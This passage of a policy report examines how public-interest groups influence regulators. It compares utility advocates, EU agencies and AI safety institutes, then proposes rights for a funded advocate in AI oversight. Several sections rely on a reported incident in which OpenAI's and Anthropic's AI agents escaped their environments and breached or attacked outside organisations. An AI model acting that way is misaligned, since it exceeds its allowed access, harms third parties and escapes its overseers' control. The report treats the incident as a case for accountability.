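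But even if AISI were independent of ministers, it would still have to ask companies for access to their models, and it might have less bargaining power than a team with the government behind it. The paper also suggests exploring industry contributions to the cost of testing. A compulsory levy, like the utility charges that pay for some consumer advocates' experts, need not create a problem, but voluntary payments would let companies withdraw funding as well as access to models.

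ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* argues for turning safety institutes into regulators. ControlAI campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, which it considers a threat to human survival. Under its plan, a developer would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Data centres above 10¹⁷ operations per second and developers who build applications on a licensed model would need separate licences. A safety board could order a company to shut a model down.

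Licensing would end the dependence on goodwill, because a company that refused a test would get no licence. It would also make the institute far more valuable to capture, since large developers could try to shape licence terms that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. R Street had the same worry about safety rules. The regulator would also have to supervise many data centres that could not train a leading model in a reasonable time, because a data centre running at 10¹⁷ operations per second would take about three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. The plan includes a scientific advisory group but no seat for consumers or people affected by AI.

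The two proposals disagree about access less than they seem to. Parliament could require developers to submit models for testing and leave penalties to another body, so AISI could stop relying on developers' voluntary cooperation without becoming a regulator. The law's reach would still be limited because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) acknowledges, most of the companies that build the leading models are based in the United States and China. Britain could refuse to let them sell an untested model to British customers, but it could hardly stop them from releasing it elsewhere.

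Cavanaugh and Camilleri would reduce AISI's reliance on early access by having it also help British firms that test and certify AI become trusted suppliers. The government thinks this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The change might produce more independent testers. But AISI would be promoting an industry whose customers include the AI developers, and it would need to be willing to criticise poor testing by the firms it had helped.

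### The government's plans in late 2026

In January 2025 the UK government said it would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Twenty-two months later, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by MPs, found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of these models. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers over model access, independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It also said that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept.

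On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British law.

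An international agreement could help with the problem that a British law cannot solve alone, because it might bind the country where most of the developers are. But an agreement could take years, and until then AISI will keep its present status, requesting models from companies that are free to refuse.

### What needs to stay secret

Security is the best reason for closed work. If testers find a series of questions that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon, publishing the questions would help anyone who wanted to make one. Developers could also train a model to pass published tests without making it any safer. Trade secrets matter most before release, when a test report could reveal to competitors what a new model can do. Speed also matters then, because testers with a few weeks before a launch don't have time to consult a forum of 174 organisations.

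The institutes keep more private than these reasons justify. The case for commercial secrecy is much weaker once a model is on sale. A tight deadline is a reason not to consult people before a test, but it doesn't justify withholding information afterward. None of the three reasons justifies hiding which developers refused access, how long the testers had, or whether a company asked for changes to a report. EFSA publishes companies' safety studies with the confidential parts removed, and a safety institute could do the same with its results. Vetted outsiders could read some of the withheld material.

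AISI has already made some outside checking possible by making its testing software, Inspect, free for anyone to use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent testers rely on it. A university or a well-funded consumer group could run its own tests on a released model and compare the results with AISI's. But it could not repeat AISI's pre-release tests, or those that need a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

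Secrecy does the most harm when the testers and the company disagree. The MPs pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action in that case. The company can release the model anyway, and if AISI keeps its assessment private, no consumer group, journalist or MP will know to ask why.

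## What separates real influence from tokenism across the cases

Among the cases where outsiders have a role, US utility advocates have the strongest rights and the best evidence of influence. Outsiders have the fewest rights at the AI safety institutes, and no study shows that they have changed the institutes' work. A question mark in the table means good evidence is missing.

| Participants | See the evidence? | Speak before the decision? | Get a reasoned reply? | Can challenge the result? | Secure funding? | Protected from removal? | Measured effect |
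|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US utility advocates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Public but small | Mostly | Returns about 0.45 points lower |
| Consumer representatives at the NAIC | ? | Yes | ? | ? | Travel only | ? | ? |
| California insurance intervenors | ? | Yes | ? | ? | Repaid if they contribute | Yes, anyone may intervene | ? |
| EPA clean-air committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but others can sue | From EPA | No | No estimate, but a court sent back one limit |
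| UK food agency's Consumer Committee | Mostly | Yes | No | Mainly on legality | ? | No | ? |
| Consumer member of EFSA's board | Mostly | Yes | No | Rarely | ? | ? | ? |
| FDA consumer representatives | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely | ? | No | ? |
| Commenters on US rules | The public file | Yes, on a draft | Yes, on significant points | If they have standing | No | Mostly, anyone may comment | Some wording adopted, cause unclear |
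| EU Advisory Forum | No | Mostly on request | No | No | No | Two-year terms | Too new |
| EU Scientific Panel | A few members | Yes | Partly | No | For requested work | Largely, for two years | Too new |
| Civil society in the EU code of practice | Drafts, but not developers' minutes | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | One partial reversal, cause unclear |
| Consumer and union groups in EU AI standards | Drafts, in confidence | Yes | ? | ? | EU grants | Place guaranteed by law | One dispute won, cause unclear |
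| Outsiders at the US and UK safety institutes | Mostly published results | If invited | No | Rarely | ? | No | ? |

Only the utility study compares a regulator's decisions with and without an advocate. Most of the other gaps in the last column exist because nobody has measured the effect, so they are not evidence of failure.

A condition is necessary if influence never occurs without it, and sufficient if influence always follows from it. One measured success can't establish either. We can't tell even from the rate reviews which right produced the influence, because the advocates' offices have much the same powers. Cases that break the pattern are more informative.

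### Access to the firm's evidence

Access alone is clearly not sufficient. Consumer representatives saw both risk estimates for British sausage skins without visibly changing the decision.

Access is not always necessary either. Public-interest groups won the argument over the definition of risk in EU standards by relying on the wording of the AI Act, which anyone can read. The American campaign against tying down nursing home residents publicised homes that had stopped the practice, which didn't require access to any company's files.

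Those disputes were about what the law meant or how to treat people. To challenge a firm's factual claims, though, outsiders probably need access to its records or systems. An advocate who says a utility has overstated its costs needs the accounts, and a group that doubts an AI developer's safety claims needs the test results or a way to run its own tests.

### Staff and money

Outsiders do not need to match the industry's spending to have real influence. The average utility in Fremeth and colleagues' data had revenue of about $1.4 billion in 2007, roughly a thousand times the budget of the average advocate's office.

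*Understanding bias better* (Redert and Bursens, 2024) examines the advisory groups of two EU financial agencies, one for banking and one for insurance and pensions. The law requires each 30-member group to have a balanced membership, and the agencies must report how they used the groups' advice or why they didn't. On paper, these rules are stronger than those for the AI Act's Advisory Forum.

Redert and Bursens interviewed 13 members in early 2020. Most described friendly discussions in which people tried to agree, and some said they had changed their minds. However, nine named lack of money as an obstacle, and eight described large differences in staff support. Business members often led the drafting because they had lawyers and assistants. The agencies paid other members' travel costs for full meetings but not for the working groups, which wrote the first drafts. Ideas on Europe's *The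 difficult role of consumer groups in the shaping of financial regulation* quotes a member whose organisation had a yearly budget of €240,000 and who sat at meetings next to someone from an association that managed almost €10 trillion.

The interviews can't establish that the final rules favoured business, because the sample was small, only two of the 13 interviewees represented business, and the researchers could not observe a meeting. But they do show how a group with balanced membership can still give one-sided advice. They also show a weakness in the duty to reply, since an agency may carefully answer advice that the industry largely wrote.

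Some members said discussions of pensions were more equal because the group needed to know how rules affected people as well as how markets worked. The same may be true of AI companions or hiring software, where a consumer group can collect complaints that a developer has never seen, but it is less likely for tests for biological weapons.

Some paid or volunteer expertise is close to necessary on technical questions, but an agency with no duty to respond to it can ignore it. The FDA, for example, approved aducanumab against the advice of its expert advisers.

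### A duty to give reasons

The best evidence for a duty to answer advice comes from comparing EPA's two science boards. In the dispute over fine particles, a court enforced EPA's duty to answer its clean-air committee. EPA has no such duty to the Science Advisory Board, and there is no comparable case involving that board. The boards also do different jobs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

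The duty matters when the regulator would prefer to say no, but it is unnecessary when officials already want the advice, as they may when it helps them do what they had planned. The EU's AI Office had no obligation to use the Scientific Panel's questions about escaped models, but according to the Commission it did so.

A duty to give reasons guarantees a response but not a change in the decision. The EPA successfully defended an ozone limit weaker than its committee had advised, and US agencies often reply to comments on proposed rules without changing them. The duty makes a good argument harder to reject, but it can't help a group that has no good argument or can't afford to prepare one.

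### A right to challenge

States and environmental groups could sue over the 2006 limit, although the clean-air committee could not. An advisory body therefore does not need the right to challenge a decision, as long as someone else with a reason to sue has that right.

This arrangement lets a scientific committee concentrate on the science while campaigners do the fighting. But if nobody with standing cares about the subject, or those who do can't afford a lawyer, the duty to give reasons loses much of its force. Moss and Carpenter report the legal scholar Elizabeth Magill's view that courts help weak groups as well as strong ones, but can act only once a rule exists and someone with standing has sued.

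A successful challenge may also change little for years, as it did with fine particles. So a right to challenge is not sufficient, and the adviser doesn't need to be the one who holds it. But it is hard to find a case where outsiders prevailed against a regulator determined to resist when nobody could appeal to a court, a legislature or the public.

Real influence seems to require all of the conditions together. A group needs enough evidence and expertise to make a specific argument, the regulator has to answer it, and somebody has to be able to object to a bad answer. Strengthening one condition does little if another is missing. The utility advocates are the only participants in the table who control all three themselves.

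### Who fills the seats

An advisory group can also lose its value before it meets if the regulator chooses its members. *EU agencies' stakeholder bodies* (Busuioc and Jevnaker, 2022) examined the laws, internal rules and websites of all 34 decentralised EU agencies. Sixteen had a permanent group made up mainly of outside interests. EU law required 11 of these groups, and agencies set up the other five voluntarily. The law specified the full membership of only five of the required groups.

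The groups varied widely. The border agency Frontex chose a forum of 14 members, while the asylum agency, which works in the same field, admitted more than 230 organisations. The law required the aviation safety agency to represent everyone its work affected, but the agency filled its group mainly with industry. The agency also gave the group a say in making rules, well beyond the role described in the law.

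Busuioc and Jevnaker worry that an agency can use a friendly group to show politicians that its plans have support, which makes those plans harder to oppose. They did not test whether this happened, and they do not assume bad motives, since an aviation agency needs to hear from people who build and fly aircraft.

Writing the balance of seats into law makes it harder for an agency to pack an advisory group, but legislators can still change the law. Better Finance (2020), which campaigns for users of financial services, objected when a reform of the EU's financial agencies changed how the 30 seats in each advisory group were divided. Industry's seats rose from 10 to 13, academics' fell from five to four, and those shared by consumers, employees, small businesses and other users fell from 15 to 13.

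Protection from removal affects how long influence lasts more than whether it occurs. EPA's clean-air advisers had no such protection when their advice helped defeat the 2006 limit in court, but later administrations could replace them.

### When the record replaces a response

An agency can also meet its duty to consult by documenting that it consulted people, without changing anything in response. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, call this the "legibility trap". The agency has to account for its consultations, so it records them in forms that it can count and file, such as attendance figures, coded feedback and compliance reports. It chooses these categories before anyone speaks. A demand not to use the system at all fits them less easily than a question about data security, so it tends to disappear from the record, even though it would restrict the agency most.

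Pandey and Saxena looked for this pattern in 22 documents about three American cases. They noted who spoke in each document, how the document described the public's contribution and justified the decision, and which comments people had made elsewhere that it left out.

The clearest case is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses software to score the risk of child mistreatment when someone calls its hotline. The county described community engagement as a priority and counted six project meetings. Another document names the people the county consulted, including agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups and a family court judge. Families whose data the software uses do not appear as participants in any of the documents. The official documents also do not discuss the objection that the software treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting.

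In Detroit, residents campaigned for years against police use of facial recognition, but the city council extended the contract for it in 2020. A 2021 ordinance then required a public hearing and a council vote before the police could use new surveillance technology. It made an exception for emergencies and let the police decide what counted as one.

Oakland, California, did better. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after it has considered a recommendation from a privacy commission and found that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute this partial success to four features:

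- The law provided for refusal before any particular consultation began.
- The commission was independent of the police.
- The city had to justify the technology, so residents did not have to prove it harmful.
- The police had to report on its use every year.

Even so, Oakland's commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had not provided documents the commission requested. This supports the idea of a chain, since the commission had a strong legal position but lacked the staff and information to use it fully.

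The argument is persuasive about Allegheny and less so about Detroit. The source for the 2020 council meeting is a report by the radio station WDET, which can't show what the official record left out. Council members also heard the demand to end the contract and voted against it, which is different from filtering the objection out. Counting every defeat as a case of the trap would make the argument impossible to disprove.

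The study also doesn't compare agencies that keep detailed records with agencies that don't, so it can't establish that record-keeping causes the problem. Both authors coded all the documents and settled disagreements by discussion, but didn't publish a measure of how often they had initially agreed. They add that repeatedly consulting people without answering them damages their capacity for political action. Their main evidence is the experience of one Detroit organiser, Tawana Petty, who described herself as "beyond exhausted".

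In utility regulation, records can have the opposite effect, since an advocate's testimony has force only because it is on the record. The effect depends on whether anyone with power has to answer what the record contains. Pandey and Saxena's advice is compatible with this, since they want agencies to publish demands not to use a system and to treat a failure to respond as a fault to correct.

A larger study gives some support to the worry that agencies benefit from appearing to listen. *Keep your principals close, but your stakeholders closer* (Joosen, Verhoest and colleagues, 2026) examined 532 draft rules that five EU agencies sent to the Commission, using software to count positive and negative words in the agencies' replies to consultation comments. A draft with entirely positive replies was about 2.3 times as likely to win approval on any given day as one with entirely negative replies.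 A more diverse set of participants made no significant difference by itself.

The study measured how responsive the agencies sounded, not whether they changed the drafts. An uncontroversial draft could also produce both friendly replies and quick approval. The result still suggests that an agency may gain from describing its consultation warmly, regardless of who took part.

### Sympathetic politicians

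The same politicians may create utility advocates and appoint tough commissioners, a possibility that the comparison of rate reviews could not fully exclude.

Research on why states created advocates makes this less likely. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006), in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, found that rising fuel costs played a part but political conditions mattered more. They concluded that legislatures funded advocates to protect supporters who might be vulnerable under a later, less friendly government. Fremeth and colleagues note that these states tended to have precarious Democratic majorities. A party that expects to lose power can't rely on choosing the commissioners for long, so it has good reason to leave an advocate in place.

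The rate reviews also contradict the simplest version of the explanation. Commissions made up entirely of Democrats allowed returns about 0.3 percentage points higher than commissions with no Democrats, other things being equal. So the party most likely to create advocates did not appoint commissioners who were tougher on companies. But party is only a rough guide to how much politicians care about electricity bills.

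In the same data, elected commissions allowed returns about 2.6 percentage points lower than appointed ones did. That difference is probably too large to take literally, since the average return was 13.5% and the estimate depends on states that changed how they chose commissioners. But it suggests that who a regulator answers to may matter at least as much as who appears before it.

### Public attention

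Advocates may also do well because voters care about electricity prices. Public attention can change what regulators do. Moss and Carpenter cite research showing that American mine-safety officials enforce the rules more aggressively after well-publicised disasters. They also note that after the contamination at Love Canal in New York State became national news, Congress passed a 1980 law to clean up toxic waste despite the chemical industry's objections.

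*Who benefits from stakeholder consultations?* (Joosen, Leidorf-Tidå and Busuioc, 2026) examined parliamentary attention in EU financial regulation, where the same formal duty to consult applied throughout. It compared 217 proposals from three agencies with the hearings that a European Parliament committee held about those agencies. The committee held more hearings when more organisations had commented and when the comments conflicted more. The diversity of the commenters had no significant effect.

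The number of commenters mattered more when the comments were positive, perhaps because members of the Parliament like to be associated with popular proposals. The researchers had expected large numbers of critical comments to alarm the politicians. The study counted hearings about an agency, but those hearings might have concerned a different proposal, and it did not check whether any rule changed.

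Public attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for influence. The petition against glyphosate attracted plenty of it but did not win a ban. The Texas public insurance counsel contributed to a ban on discretionary clauses, which few customers had noticed.

### What a number makes possible

AI risk is hard to measure, unlike utility returns, and this is partly a problem for researchers. They can detect a fall of half a percentage point in allowed returns, but nobody has a similar measure of whether a safety institute asked harder questions because a consumer group was present.

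Participants may also have more influence when they recommend a specific number. The two best cases of influence in the table both concern a number, one a percentage return and the other a limit in micrograms. When a committee and an agency name different limits, everyone can see the disagreement, and a court can ask for the reason. An agency can more easily claim to have followed vague advice, such as to "take children's health seriously". A number isn't enough, since the FDA's advisers voted clearly and the agency still decided against them, but it makes a duty to give reasons much easier to enforce.

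Many questions about AI have no agreed number, or even an agreed goal. Moss and Carpenter cite work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty showing that in very complex fields a regulator can appear to favour industry even when it is trying to serve the public, because only companies have the specialised information it needs. Outsiders who lose an argument about AI may therefore struggle to tell whether the regulator was captured, lacked information or had a better argument.

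Some requests about AI oversight are specific enough to check. A group can ask for a test before release, a deadline for reporting incidents or a minimum period of access for outside evaluators. Anyone can later see whether the regulator adopted the request, even if nobody can yet measure how much safer the change made the public.

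## A design for an AI regulator and an AI safety institute

A legislature could give public-interest groups in AI oversight most of what makes utility advocates effective: access to evidence, paid experts, a regulator that has to respond to their arguments, and a right of appeal. These rights suit a regulator because it makes decisions that someone can contest. A safety institute makes few such decisions, so these groups need rights over what it tests, what it publishes and what it agrees with developers.

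One workable design gives most of these rights to a publicly funded advocate with its own lawyers and engineers. A forum of public-interest groups gives advice, and a fund repays groups that bring useful evidence to a case. These choices are based partly on evidence and partly on judgement.

| Choice | At the regulator | At the safety institute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Outside bodies nominate the advocate, who serves a fixed term | The same advocate covers the institute | Evidence for the problem, judgement for the remedy |
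| Money | Compulsory levy on developers, plus repaid costs | A share of the same levy | Evidence that small public budgets can work, judgement on the levy |
| Access | Vetted staff read the case file | Vetted staff read test plans and full results | Judgement, supported by a similar EU procedure |
| Written reply | On rules, remedies and closed cases | On test plans and withheld results | Good evidence for regulators, judgement for institutes |
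| Appeal | To a court | To a parliamentary committee or information commissioner | Some evidence for regulators, judgement for institutes |
| Power to prosecute | None at first | None | Theory and judgement |

### Appointments and terms

A consumer body, a trade union federation and a civil rights group could nominate candidates to head the advocate's office, and a committee of the legislature could choose among them. The head would serve a single six-year term, and only misconduct or neglect would justify dismissal. If the post stayed empty for three months, the nominating bodies would fill it. These rules respond to events at the EPA, where administrators replaced advisers or left seats vacant. No study shows that six years is the right length, but a head who can't be reappointed has no reason to please the committee to win a second term.

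A reserved seat gives weaker protection. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a June draft of a state bill that proposed a seven-member AI standards commission, with one seat for civil society and one for workers. The governor would have chosen both, along with two business members and an academic, and could have reappointed them every four years. A governor who disliked criticism could have filled the two reserved seats with mild critics and still met every requirement.

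### Who pays

A levy makes developers pay without letting them decide how much. The law should set the advocate's budget first and then divide the cost among developers by revenue. With a budget of $10 million, a developer with 40% of the industry's revenue would pay $4 million. If the levy were a fixed percentage of revenue, the advocate's income would grow with the industry, giving the office a stake in the industry's success. Fixing the budget for several years at a time would make it harder for a minister to punish the office for bringing an unwelcome case.

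Other groups could recover their costs as intervenors do in California insurance cases. They should receive part of the money in advance, since a small charity can't wait a year for payment. Someone outside the regulator should decide which groups get funding, because the Federal Trade Commission's programme lost credibility by paying groups that supported the commission's own proposals.

Every participant, including companies and universities, should attach a short statement to its submissions. The statement would disclose the participant's large funders, whether those funders hold stakes in AI companies, and the participant's recent work for developers.

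### Four tiers of access

The EU's confidentiality rule (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*) protects trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security. These are good reasons for secrecy, but they do not all justify excluding the same people. For example, an engineer working for a consumer advocate might need to read source code that a developer's competitors should not see.

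| Tier | Who has access | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Models tested, length of access, refusals, main findings, changes the company asked for, a description of each redaction |
| Forum | Members who accept confidentiality | Draft guidance, redacted reports, test plans without the actual prompts |
| Vetted | Named lawyers and engineers from the advocate's office | Unredacted reports, incident logs, supervised use of the model |
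| Restricted | Government testers and one or two security-cleared experts from the advocate's office | Working instructions for weapons or cyberattacks, unfixed software flaws, classified material |

EU law already has something like the vetted tier, but only for the company under investigation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how the European Commission investigates developers of general-purpose models. The accused developer can name outside lawyers, economists and technical experts to read the unredacted file, including other companies' secrets. They can't be the developer's employees or pass on what they read. If they join the developer or another company in the same market within three years of the investigation's end, they must tell the Commission. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

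A legislature could extend similar terms to an advocate. It would have to create a right of access for the advocate, because the developer's access rests on its right to defend itself, which an advocate does not have. But if the Commission can trust one company's experts with another company's secrets, it should be able to trust a public office with them.

The regulation also has a useful check on excessive secrecy. The Commission can require a company to mark each secret, justify it, supply a redacted copy and describe what it removed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. When the Commission rejects a secrecy claim, the company has a week to object before the Commission decides. These steps are optional for the Commission, but a new law could make them routine. A safety institute could write them into its agreements with developers.

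Courts that hear secret evidence have found that vetting lawyers does not solve every problem. Since 1997 Britain has used "special advocates", security-cleared lawyers for people who are not allowed to see the evidence against them. After reading the secret material, special advocates usually need permission to discuss the case with the person they represent, so they can't easily ask for an innocent explanation. An advocate in AI oversight who read about a hidden flaw would have similar trouble asking users whether they had noticed it. The advocate should therefore consult affected groups before opening the file, and have a quick way to get follow-up questions approved.

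Under a 2015 law, the US court that authorises intelligence surveillance can hear from security-cleared outside lawyers, but the judges can decide that a case does not need one. An advocate in AI oversight should have access by right, because a regulator that has grown close to a developer is unlikely to invite anyone to check its work.

Even with the tiers, the public would have to trust a handful of vetted staff, who might come to share the officials' outlook after years of working beside them, and other groups could not see enough to notice. Rotating the staff would help a little. Information could also leak. While a company can sue over a stolen trade secret, nobody can take back instructions for a biological weapon, so the restricted tier has to stay very small. Ministers could also hide an embarrassing result in that tier by calling it a security matter. A judge could review a sample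 of these decisions, though judges are often reluctant to overrule security officials.

### Replies and appeals

The regulator should have to answer only the advocate's formal recommendations on draft rules, remedies, and decisions to open or close a case, because a duty to answer everything would let any well-staffed organisation swamp it. It would have 30 days to say what it rejected and why, and would publish the answer with confidential information removed. Page limits would also help, as in the EU, where an accused developer's reply to preliminary findings can be at most 50 pages, excluding supporting evidence.

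On appeal, a court would ask whether the regulator had considered the evidence and given adequate reasons, but it would not choose the remedy itself. The advocate could also ask the court to set a deadline if the regulator had left a complaint undecided for six months.

This design does not go as far as tripartism, which would also let the advocate prosecute the developer. Courts have already made regulators reconsider badly explained decisions, but the effect of letting an advocate prosecute an AI developer is unknown. A legislature could add the right to prosecute later if the regulator kept ignoring strong cases.

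### Rights at a safety institute

The first right at an institute concerns its test plans. Each year the institute would publish the dangers it planned to test for, but keep the exact prompts secret. The advocate and forum could propose other dangers. A group worried about discrimination could not force the institute to test for it, but the institute would have to explain a refusal in writing.

Second, the institute and the developer would agree on a publication date before testing began, when neither knew the results. The summary would appear on that date even if the developer disliked it, and would record any changes the developer had requested.

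Third, the institute would publish its agreements with developers in full, including any promises about investment. The agreements should set a minimum testing period and specify which version of the model the testers get. The institute could also ask developers to switch off logs that record what its testers do, since the logs might reveal its methods. The European Commission can require this of developers when it tests their models.

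Developers may accept more openness than they now offer. The California committee quotes Anthropic's June 2026 framework for a law on independent evaluation. Under the framework, evaluators would read a developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models, and publish a review saying whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they agreed with the developer's estimate of the risk. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish concerns about the developer's conduct. A developer might be less willing to accept a damaging review of its own model. Still, the British and American institutes could ask Anthropic and its competitors to sign such terms before any law passes.

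### An investigation from start to finish

The cases of the escaped AI agents show how these rights might work in practice. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's agents attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its requests for information.

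The table shows such a case in eight steps, based on current EU procedure. It compares a forum that has today's powers, a funded advocate that has the rights proposed here, and a full tripartite party that could also negotiate and prosecute.

| Step | Advisory forum | Funded advocate | Full tripartite party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The incident comes to light | Discusses it, but needs a request to give an opinion | Files a complaint that the regulator must answer | Files a complaint and reads what the regulator has |
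| 2. The regulator questions the developer | Suggests questions if asked | Proposes questions, and vetted staff read the answers | Proposes questions and reads the answers |
| 3. The regulator decides whether the law applies | Gives a view if asked | Argues the point and gets a reasoned reply | Can bring a case that makes a court decide |
| 4. Experts test the model | Has no part | Comments on the test plan and reads the results | Reads the results and uses them in its own case |
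| 5. The regulator considers urgent limits | Has no part | Argues for or against them | Can ask a court to impose them |
| 6. The developer answers the findings | Has no part | Files its own answer by the same deadline | Files an answer and questions the developer |
| 7. The regulator and developer negotiate | Hears the result | Comments on the draft deal | Sits at the table |
| 8. The regulator fines the developer or closes the case | Can mention it in its annual report | Appeals if the reasons are poor | Appeals or prosecutes the developer itself |

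Public-interest groups have trouble even filing a complaint. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints only from companies that build systems on a developer's model. An organisation hacked by an escaped AI agent could not use the channel unless it also built on that developer's model. A separate tool takes anonymous reports from people with professional links to AI companies. *Article 85* of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority, but the AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

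At the second step, the AI Office began with documents that the companies had volunteered. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office found these inadequate and followed up with formal requests. The Scientific Panel contributed questions. An advocate for the people affected could add others, such as whose data the agents read and how soon the developer notified the organisations the agents had entered.

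The third step could end the case. The AI Act exempts models made and used only for scientific research and development, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A model intended for sale hardly fits that description. But the Act as passed in 2024 also excludes testing before a model reaches the market, unless it takes place in real-world conditions. Lawyers told Euronews that the Act does not cover testing. Stanciuc reports the opposite argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the AI Office quietly accepted the lawyers' view, the public might never learn why it had dropped the case. An advocate could demand the reasons and challenge them in court.

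For the fourth step, the Commission can demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have. It can also appoint independent experts, after checking their contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Under the regulation, only the developer may object that an expert lacks independence. An advocate should have that right too, since a public-interest group is more likely than the developer to object to an expert who is too close to the industry.

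In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and early evidence of a breach. The technology industry association CCIA Europe objected in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) that this power went beyond the AI Act, gave developers no hearing and could disrupt products built on the model. The final regulation kept the power. The demand for a hearing is reasonable if a ban lasts for months, but less so if it lasts for a few days while agents are attacking other systems. An advocate might take the developer's side if many people relied on the model and the danger was small.

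Adding an advocate need not lengthen the sixth step. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the advocate could prepare its own answer in the same period.

The negotiation is the step most exposed to capture. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer alone. If the developer promises to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Both sides may want the case to end, and nobody represents the organisations that the agents entered. In EU competition cases, the Commission must publish a summary of such promises and allow at least a month for comments before it accepts them. Applying this rule to AI cases would let an advocate replace a vague promise to improve containment with one that people could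 check, such as a duty to notify victims within 24 hours or an outside audit after six months.

An advocate that joined the talks as a third party could press for these terms while they are easier to change. However, it would then share responsibility for the deal, and the developer might say less in front of it. Publishing the draft instead gives the advocate less influence but leaves it free to criticise the deal.

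At the last step, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). Before closing a case that began with a complaint from a company building on the model, the Commission must hear that company's views. Extending this right to the advocate would be a small change. A tripartite party could instead prosecute the developer, which would matter most if the AI Office were captured. But if the party and the regulator disagreed, the developer could face two cases over the same incident.

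### Licensed private overseers

Private organisations could instead compete to oversee developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) develops this idea from legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. A government commission would license several private overseers. Developers could choose one, follow its safety standards and submit to yearly audits. In return, nobody could sue a participating developer for harm caused by customers who misused its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

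Competition among overseers could produce better tests faster than a government agency would, but it could also help developers find a lenient overseer. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent overseer's licence, and all its clients would then lose their protection, so each developer would have a reason to avoid an overseer known to be lax. The threat may be hard to carry out, though, because the commission would be punishing careful developers for someone else's failure. Revoking a licence would also be more disruptive the larger the overseer was.

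The other problem is keeping overseers independent of the AI industry. Ball expects them to need staff from the industry and suggests making those staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and capping the number of staff with industry experience. A 2025 version of California's bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*, would have relied on a much weaker safeguard, having applicants audit their own independence.

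Ball's protection from lawsuits would not cover harm to outsiders from a model that escaped the developer's environment, so in the worked case, the organisations that the agents entered could still sue. That is sensible, but private oversight would then leave the response largely to the courts.

US states are trying several versions of independent auditing. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Auditors must get all necessary materials, according to DLA Piper (2026). California's final law, signed in September 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, its sponsor. A companion law creates a state register of auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. Connecticut has authorised a pilot, according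 to Fathom, which promotes the idea. Most of the Illinois law takes effect only in January 2027, as WSGR Data Advisor notes, so none of these schemes has produced results to judge.

The regulator could still use private auditors by assigning them to developers and paying them from the levy. The advocate could read their reports and ask the regulator to remove any negligent auditor. This would keep much of the auditors' technical skill while removing their need to please a client.

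### Citizens' panels and co-governance

A randomly chosen citizens' panel is hard to capture because nobody knows in advance who will be on it and its members have no seat to protect afterwards. But its influence depends on what happens after it reports. An Irish panel of 99 citizens heard evidence on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended legalising it, and voters removed the constitutional ban in 2018. A French panel of 150 citizens proposed climate measures in 2020, but the government weakened or dropped many of them.

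Panels suit questions of value, such as whether children should have AI companions, but they are a poor way to investigate an escaped AI agent, because that takes months of technical work. Whoever chooses the witnesses can steer the result, so the advocate and the developers should each choose some. The regulator would then have to reply to the panel in writing, as it would to the advocate.

*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes co-governance as a system in which members of the public hold part of the power to decide, help set the agenda, and meet regularly over months or years. The chapter's strongest example is Porto Alegre in Brazil, where residents decided how to spend more than 10% of the city's budget. Over 14,000 of the 1.3 million inhabitants took part each year. The chapter links the scheme to less corruption and regulatory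 capture.

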